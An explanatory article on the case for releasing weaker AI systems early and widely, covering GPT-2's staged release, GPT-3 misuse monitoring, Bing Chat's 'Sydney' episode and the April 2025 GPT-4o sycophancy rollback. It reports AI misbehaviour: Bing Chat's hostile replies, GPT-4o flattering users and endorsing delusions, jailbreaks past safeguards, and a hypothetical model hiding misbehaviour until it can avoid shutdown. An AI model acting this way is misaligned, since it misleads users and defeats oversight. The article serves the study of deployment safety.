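# Releasing weaker AI systems early and widely to learn about safety

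## What early wide release means and what it is supposed to show

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), most prominently OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, argue that releasing systems early and widely, while they are still fairly weak, helps make later ones safe. They say that large numbers of users find faults that a company's own testers would never come across, and that fixing these faults makes the next, stronger system safer. Critics doubt that lessons from a weak system apply to a strong one. They also object that the public bears the harm of the experiment, and that a long run without accidents leads people to accept more risk than they should.

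The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers justify a system's safety for a particular intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where developers discover what a model can do after training it, and in part only after putting it to use. The dispute is over how much of this discovery should happen in public.

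### Kinds of release

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whoever the users are. A company that gives its own engineers a new model as a coding assistant has deployed it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that even internal uses like this could require safety testing first.

A wide release makes a system available to anyone who wants it, usually millions of people. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models it announced in June 2026, later became the default for free ChatGPT users.

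In a limited release, the developer chooses the users and monitors what they do. Anthropic offers its model Claude Mythos 5.2 only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted, because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could also help attackers. Developers decide separately what the model will do for the people who have access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a second product, Claude Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas, so that the company can offer it more broadly.

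Staged release means releasing an AI system in steps and using the time between them to look for problems. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months of 2019, as Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. *Staged release*, an online post, notes that the term can now also mean starting with a small group of users or with some functions switched off. OpenAI started with a small group for its GPT-5.6 models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for selected partners, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* put their number at 20. The company wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. The US government had asked for this limited preview, and OpenAI said that such a process should not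 become the long-term default.

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for repeatedly releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from each, a policy it restated in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. A model for long-running tasks misbehaved during use inside the company, in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access. The episode supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI argues, but the deployment was limited and internal, so it doesn't by itself support releasing systems widely to learn from their use.

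Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process, in which the developer increases a model's exposure to the outside world as evidence of its safety accumulates. The developer can adjust settings such as the number of users, how many steps the model may take on its own, whether it can browse the web or run code, whether users can retrain it, and how closely the provider watches its output. Testing continues after release, partly because users invent applications that nobody foresaw and partly because the developer keeps changing the model. The developer must be able to end the deployment at any time.

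Under that scheme, wide release comes late, after the evidence has been gathered. The case for early wide release partly reverses this order, because much of the evidence is meant to come from wide use. *Staged release* questions the value of the intermediate steps when each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the developer's other precautions work well. But its author had the impression that no developer yet handled all the other precautions very well, and the steps matter more when a developer is bad at judging risk beforehand.

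### Five conditions

For early wide release to make later systems safer, five things have to be true together.

1. Discovery: use reveals failures that tests miss.
2. Carry-over: the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones.
3. Bearable harm: the damage that people suffer while the developer learns is small and reversible.
4. Correction: someone notices the fault, understands it and fixes it before the next system arrives.
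5. No offsetting rise in risk: the release does not itself speed up rivals or make people careless.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim that wide release leads to discoveries. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a warning about capabilities nobody has noticed. The argument from discovery fails if good tests would have found the same things, or if ordinary use never creates the circumstances in which a fault appears. For example, watching a chatbot answer short questions for a billion people reveals little about how the same model behaves when it works unattended for a week. Worse, a model might misbehave only when it has a real opportunity to gain influence or avoid being shut down, and such a model could pass the tests and behave harmlessly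 through years of conversation.

Lessons from weaker systems don't carry over if stronger systems fail in new ways. Some capabilities emerge only in larger models, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, so studying smaller models gives no warning of them. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and the failures of 2026 have intensified the dispute over how far those insights apply.

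Whether the harm from a release is bearable depends on the average failure, the worst single failure, and whether the developer can withdraw the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon. Once the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that anyone with suitable hardware can run) are public, nobody can decommission it, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Weights can become public against the developer's wishes. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but by Solaiman's account they leaked after 12 days. Shevlane and colleagues add that with a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model, even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose an extreme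 risk. Developers of such a model would have no low-risk stage of deployment to learn from.

Correction can fail at any step. Users may ignore odd behaviour or report it to people who can't act on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges developers to treat near misses, which they may now see as isolated anecdotes, as data about the health of the whole deployment. Even a visible harm can be hard to trace to a particular system, as Solaiman notes. A repair may also be superficial. If a developer trains its model directly on a failed test, the model will pass, but the test will no longer measure the risk. OpenAI's routine for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) is a simple example of correction. The company reproduces each newly discovered jailbreak, fixes the weakness, and adds the case to its future tests, though this works only for attacks it learns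 about.

The last condition concerns how a release affects everyone else. Shevlane and colleagues worried that even sharing test results with competitors before a launch could alert them and lead them to rush their own products. A public launch reveals much more. Competitive pressure also undermines existing precautions. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that if a single developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to it instead of the restricted ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) raises a less obvious danger. If a developer trains later models on the outputs that users of earlier ones chose to keep, the users' choices act as a hidden reward. That reward may conflict with the safety training, in which case learning from use would itself introduce new faults.

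Discovery and bearable harm also pull against each other. More users find more faults, and more users suffer from them.

### Why the number of users matters

Suppose that a fault appears with probability *p* each time someone uses a system. The chance that one use goes by without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent uses all go by without it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

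$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For rare faults this number stays close to zero until *n* is about as large as 1/*p*, and then climbs quickly.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 uses | In 1 million uses | In 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 63% |

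A good-sized test before release might run 3,000 trials, while a popular product might be used a billion times. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has a 0.3% chance of appearing in the test, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses.

The same formula gives a way to read a clean record. Suppose that *n* uses have passed and nobody has seen the fault. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, by the usual 95% standard, is the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound is

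$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. Three thousand trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but the trials do not show that it is low enough for a product with millions of users.

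*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of hostile prompts that researchers use to test language models. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in one of these sets, StrongREJECT. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set has only 2,100. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

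This does not mean that a release should start with a billion uses. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to convert test results into forecasts of incidents. In three million uses, the one-in-a-million fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once and is expected to cause about three failures. A developer that stopped there to investigate would probably have what it needed to begin a repair, whereas going straight to a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Raising exposure in steps therefore limits the failures that occur before a repair can begin, though the extra uses have some value, since engineers may need many cases to find a cause and rarer faults take more uses to appear.

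Testers may also be able to do some of this work without the public. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test prompt on a continuous scale of risk instead of recording only success or failure. The scores grow predictably with the number of prompts, so testers can forecast the risk at deployment scale from a sample orders of magnitude smaller. The method needs a known behaviour to measure (the paper's example is giving instructions for making chlorine gas), so it does not cover failures that nobody has thought of.

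### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas hold only if uses are independent, conditions stay the same, and people recognise failures when they occur. None of these assumptions fits AI systems well.

Trials aren't independent when many of them repeat the same situation. The incident forecasts in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* rest on 9,000 outputs per model, but these came from only 90 prompts, so faults that only other prompts would trigger could not appear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the counts developers had reported alongside results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure counted repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. Such counts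 can't be used in the rule of three as they stand. Asking each question only once doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repetitions of a prompt and settled at a higher level only after more, and models failed about 5.5% of the time even with the randomness setting at zero.

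Conditions change because the public makes requests that no tester wrote. Some people also look for weaknesses and publish what they find, so one person's discovery raises the failure rate for everyone. The developer changes the product too. A bound of 3/*n* applies to the system that was tested without failure, and anyone who extends it to an updated model or to the next generation is assuming that it still holds.

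Recognition is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of medical trials to ask, when a report lists zero harms, how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of asking a city's residents about burglaries. If 99% of them answer truthfully and report none, burglary is at least rare there, but the same answer from 10% is much weaker evidence. Most chatbot users never report anything, and some failures, such as confident wrong answers or flattery, do not look like failures to the people who receive them.

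If people recognise and report only a fraction *r* of failures, the developer learns of the fault at the rate *p* × *r*, and needs about 3/(*pr*) uses for a 95% chance of hearing about it at least once. Multiplying by *p* gives the expected number of failures over those uses, about 3/*r*, however rare the fault is. If one failure in a hundred leads to a report that someone reads, about 300 failures occur before the developer has a 95% chance of knowing. Better reporting lowers that number, while adding users only makes the failures happen sooner.

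## From GPT-2 to Bing Chat: staged and wide release, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 OpenAI initially held back its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. By the end of 2022 it was offering the far more capable ChatGPT to the public for free. The releases of these years are the earliest evidence on whether releasing language models to the public makes later models safer. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 for anyone to copy, but people could use its successors only through services that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft controlled. This difference greatly affected how well the companies could correct problems after release.

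### GPT-2: nine months from the smallest model to the largest

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user types in. It could do so coherently for several paragraphs, which OpenAI regarded as a new capability. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the fears behind this decision: fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Most academics in the field disliked the secrecy. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage.

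The other three followed by November. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not surveyed |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. OpenAI had each model write 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the good stories. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

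The last step up in size added only 0.19 points, which could have been chance with that many readers. OpenAI said in November that this small gap made it more inclined to release the largest model. That argument compares each model only with the one before it, so many small steps could add up to a large increase without any one of them counting against release. The largest model was clearly more convincing than the 355-million version. The average is also a poor guide to what a propagandist could do, since he would keep only the best outputs. The two largest models differed mainly in their best stories, though the numbers are small. 19 of the 200 readers gave the largest model's story full marks, against 14 for the next size down. OpenAI reported in August that in an earlier survey, for which a person had selected some of the samples, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible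 and 83% found real New York Times articles credible.

Readers were also forgiving. One objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, but many who noticed errors still judged a story by whether it seemed plausible, and none of them suggested that it had no human author.

A simple program that compared the frequencies of words and word pairs could tell human text from GPT-2's with 88% accuracy when the smallest model had written the fakes and 74% when the largest had. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI built a stronger detector from another language model, RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, but thought a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 95 of the machine posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900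 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would then be human. At 99.9%, it would flag roughly 100 machine posts and 10 human ones.

These experiments also provided a small test of whether lessons from smaller models apply to larger ones. Detectors that OpenAI trained on the output of larger models worked well on smaller ones, but detectors trained on smaller models did worse on larger ones. A detector trained on the model published in February would therefore have been less reliable on the one published in November. In May, OpenAI partly addressed this by publishing sample outputs from all four models, including the two it was still withholding. Bias changed less with size. Solaiman and colleagues collected at least 100 continuations of each test phrase and found no significant difference between the two largest models in bias about gender, race or religion, though the largest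 responded more often in Bangla to a Bangla sentence.

OpenAI's other findings were more worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism retrained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, one each of white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. They prompted each copy with the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of the source texts, although one white-supremacist output included several lines of argument against Christianity. Retraining also made the text much harder for Grover, an existing detector, to recognise as machine-written. But Grover almost never labelled human writing as machine-written, so the researchers thought a network would deserve suspicion if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged.

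So OpenAI knew before the final release that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, but it went ahead because it saw nobody doing so. Its staff had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February and mostly with little technical understanding, but saw no code or working tools for it. The company admitted that it could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies this way, so the lack of observed misuse is better evidence about spammers and hobbyists than about the people most able to do damage.

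### How outsiders limited the plan

Withholding a model delays misuse only while nobody else builds one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models then published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing, which Google supplied, and reported that they had reused much of Grover's code. They argued that secrecy was pointless when so many people could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text. Vanya Cohen added in MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

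The first of these arguments is hard to answer. The second is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted it. RoBERTa, which isn't built to generate text, was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

OpenAI's restraint influenced others for a while. Hugging Face, an AI company, and the team behind Grover also held back their larger models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish a replica of GPT-2, but he changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI published its last version anyway, saying it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

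Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the exercise "a useful experiment". It is only modest evidence that developers can learn from wide release, because nearly all the measurements came from OpenAI's staff and from four university groups with private access to the models. Those groups were not fully independent, because they needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, although the company could refuse only on safety grounds. Public use produced a list of beneficial applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and no visible abuse. If the forum monitoring had found a serious campaign of abuse in September, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but the first three models would have stayed in circulation.

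### GPT-3 behind a monitored interface

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently in June 2020, through an application programming interface (API). Customers' programs sent text to the company's servers and received the model's continuation. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it chose this arrangement because sales would pay for research and because it could restrict access if harmful uses appeared. The company began with a private test, reviewed what customers intended to build and limited how much text they could generate.

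Almost two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and that the misuse was often not the kind it had expected. Its rules and monitoring had concentrated on misleading political content and malware, but the abuses it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these abuses, and had foreseen others without expecting them to be so common.

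OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a trial, and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts amplifying a misleading story might be the greater danger. Nobody could have learned this from GPT-3's answers to test questions, because OpenAI's mistake was about how people would use the model.

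Existing academic tests had similar gaps. Some measured a single bias, such as gender stereotypes about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although the product wrote free text. OpenAI built its own classifiers for hate speech, harassment, self-harm and other prohibited content, and used them to monitor customers and to remove such material from the training data of later models. The company conceded that it had filtered GPT-3's training data too lightly because it had first thought of the model as an internal research project. It also conceded that it was slow to act on abuses for which it had no policy.

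OpenAI wrote the account itself, gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, and saw only the misuse its monitoring could detect. A medical spammer is easy to spot because they send a lot of similar text, while a careful influence operation may look like ordinary copywriting. The records could therefore show little disinformation partly because OpenAI failed to detect it. The claim that unexpected kinds of abuse appeared is better supported, since one confirmed case of each kind is enough to establish it.

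The discoveries came from a limited release. OpenAI removed the waiting list only after it had become more confident that it could detect misuse. Gathering evidence before widening access is roughly the order that Shevlane and colleagues recommend. Control over the servers continued to help later. OpenAI and Microsoft identified state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. OpenAI points out that the same groups could have run a published model on their own machines without the developer knowing.

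### What the public found in ChatGPT and Bing Chat

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) describes how researchers in various fields began posting informal experiments in which they tried to get dangerous information out of it. ChatGPT also invented information. The Decoder warned that the chatbot's moderation was unlikely to prevent its misuse in education, for spam comments and for machine-written blogs.

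GPT-2's stories had already been full of fabrications, and the Cornell survey had shown in 2019 that readers tend to explain errors away. Although the problem had been known for three years, the much stronger model still made things up, and readers presumably still excused its errors. Public access added many more people looking for ways around the safeguards.

Bing Chat followed in February 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added the chatbot to its search engine and opened it to testers in more than 169 countries. The release was formally a limited preview, but the testers included journalists, and their conversations soon became news. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that he was not happily married, and in one exchange it expressed a wish to steal nuclear codes, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply*.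 Other users got it to disclose internal information.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). The Bing team explained in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model, that most people found their answer within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Testers who mostly hold short conversations may rarely encounter this fault, but at that rate a million public conversations would include about 10,000 long ones.

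The limit took effect quickly and for every user at once, but it kept people from triggering the fault rather than fixing it. After users complained, Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation and sixty per day, and planned to raise the daily limit to 100, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

### The complaint from India

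Public testing may not have been needed to find this fault. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, described an abusive Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. Fortune (2023) reported that its replies included "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, reproduced more of the thread and thought it showed all the misbehaviour seen in the February conversations. When Gupta complained to the chatbot itself, it replied that it did not want her feedback.

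The exchange took place during company testing in India, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). It looked very much as if Microsoft had received a warning and ignored it.

Microsoft, however, told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, that it had begun testing the feature more than a year before, and that the results had informed its later work. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) described months of attempts to fix aggressive replies that dated back to November. "Unheeded" is therefore too strong a word, at least for the problem as a whole. There is no public record of whether anyone at Microsoft acted on Gupta's post in particular.

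Microsoft's defence makes the case more troubling in another respect. If the company had missed the complaint, better handling of user reports would have solved the problem. But if it knew about the hostility and worked on it for months, then the limited trial had revealed a fault that carried over to the newer model, and Microsoft still failed to correct it before the public launch. The wide launch added publicity, and Microsoft imposed the limit on conversation length within weeks.

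### Did ChatGPT's release speed up its rivals?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AI development would become a race without time for precautions. The company quoted that line in March 2022, eight months before it launched ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues had noted that the effect of one developer's decision to publish often depends on what other developers do, and that OpenAI had not known before GPT-2 how soon others would have a similar model.

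In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for the AI race. He says it caused a massive increase in the use of language models and in spending on them, and turned OpenAI into a product company. He adds that rivals can learn directly from a released model, such as by training their own models on its answers, and that a developer who releases every model as soon as it is ready teaches the rest of the industry to do the same. Google, whose search business a chatbot could threaten, announced its own public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

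The reply is that others would soon have released a chatbot anyway, which is partly convincing. Microsoft was testing one on users in India before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the public excitement of that winter cannot have caused the most important model of the following year. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so its plans show little about what an independent competitor would have done.

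Anthropic is a better test case, and it offers evidence for both sides. The company says it had a version of its model Claude in 2022 and held it back. ChatGPT was therefore not far ahead of everyone else's technology, and somebody would probably have launched a comparable product before long. But Anthropic could have released first and chose not to, which shows that competitors do not always release what they have. If several companies had been waiting, they might have kept waiting for some time. Once ChatGPT was public, holding back a similar model would do much less to slow the field and would lose its owner customers.

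I think the increase in money and attention matters most, and the reply barely addresses it. Even if a rival would have launched a chatbot six months later, ChatGPT's launch had by then brought six months of heavy investment, which left developers of later systems that much less time to learn from earlier ones. Nobody can measure the lost time, because we can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. Still, the public launch caused that loss, whereas OpenAI had already learned a good deal about misuse from GPT-3's monitored customers without attracting similar money and attention.

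### OpenAI's new account of GPT-2

In its March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI gave a new explanation of how it had handled GPT-2 in 2019. It said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do people's cognitive work as well as they can, to arrive in one sudden leap. Developers who expect a leap can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with what OpenAI called "outsized caution", as it had done with GPT-2. The company now expects gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It made iterative deployment a principle and concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

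This differs from what the company had written before. The 2019 report gave the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam as the reason for the delay. In its comment to the US government a year before the new statement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as an experiment with staged release and said that the absence of significant misuse had made it confident enough to publish the full model. Neither document gives an expected leap to AGI as a reason.

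Miles Brundage objected publicly. He had helped write the 2019 report and the 2022 post on GPT-3, and later left OpenAI. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He appears to be right about the history.

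His larger worry was the burden of proof. He read the statement as suggesting that "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and he thought this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. OpenAI's best reply is in the statement itself, where it said that the time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might confine a future model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI had also accepted a burden of proof for some dangers in 2024, when it said that it would not deploy a model it rated as a high or critical risk, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium.

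The reply does not answer the rest of Brundage's point. Rules for a few named dangers do not help with dangers nobody has listed, and GPT-3 had shown how often such lists are wrong. The quiet outcome of 2019 does not prove that the caution was a mistake, either. Critics had wanted the full model made public immediately, when no one knew what people would do with it. Waiting nine months was a way to find out with little downside. thezvi, who supports iterative deployment for present systems, argues that iterative deployment is worth doing only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. OpenAI did say in August 2019 that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might lead it to stop.

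Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected to the principle of gradual rollouts. He told Nolan that they may expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with. OpenAI's answer, first given in 2023, is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways in which people will use or abuse a model. The medical spam and the useless length limit are good evidence that some real use is needed, but a few thousand monitored customers might have revealed both. Chaudhry's objection is strongest where OpenAI releases a model more widely than it needs to for such lessons. It also becomes stronger as the step from one model to the next gets larger. Robert Trager of Oxford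 University thought that step could be too large for lessons to transfer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, thought the statement was marketing and "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation. That accusation is unfair to GPT-4, the best counterexample from these years. OpenAI tested and modified it from August 2022 until its launch in March 2023, and gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks early access to look for the worst uses, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. But OpenAI alone decided when it had tested GPT-4 enough, and it was competing for customers at the time.

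## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default, and the chatbot began to flatter people. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks before the public found the problem.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints started at once. One user proposed, as a joke, opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*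 (2025). That New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users got it later on the 29th, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

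### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI first tests a new version on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. This update's results generally looked good. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have tested for it before release, which weakens the claim that only the public could find it.

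The safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user do harm. They also included questions about suicide and health, but a chatbot can praise the bad ideas of a user who isn't malicious and mentions neither subject. OpenAI reserved its more extensive checks, such as red teaming (paying or inviting people to attack a model to find its faults), for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

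OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

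In the expert spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off in these sessions. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean OpenAI had identified the fault by name before the launch.

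OpenAI overruled its testers because users had rated the update well, and it later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, thought overruling the testers was the company's biggest mistake.

### How user approval misled OpenAI twice

After a language model has learned from text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

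Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8-0.3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6+0.3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds one third. If *w* starts at zero, a change that raises it by 0.2 would do no visible damage. A second such change would bring it to 0.4, and training would then favour flattery, even though the main signal would still reward honesty more.

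Thumbs-up ratings also helped to decide the A/B test. A model trained to get approval will get it in a trial too, so the test was not an independent check on the training. More participants would only have made the same misleading measurement more precise. A larger sample helps to catch rare failures, but people met this one constantly and rated it as a success.

Flattery is hard to recognise from inside one conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a model's neutral feedback on a piece of work with its feedback after the user had expressed an opinion of the work or claimed to have made it. The feedback generally became more positive once users said they liked the work, though much less so when the model had an objective persona. Someone asking about their own poem sees only one of the two replies. Some people also enjoy the praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns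 of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about it in about 10% of the user discussions it examined, and complaints that it had damaged trust in only 1.3%. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user later regretted believing it.

The public objected quickly when the A/B testers had not. Part of the reason must be that people outside the test could post screenshots and explain what was wrong, whereas the test recorded ratings and visits. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the average tester. A few thousand volunteers who could send written comments might have raised the same objections. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it said it might add an opt-in "alpha" stage to hear directly from interested users before a launch.

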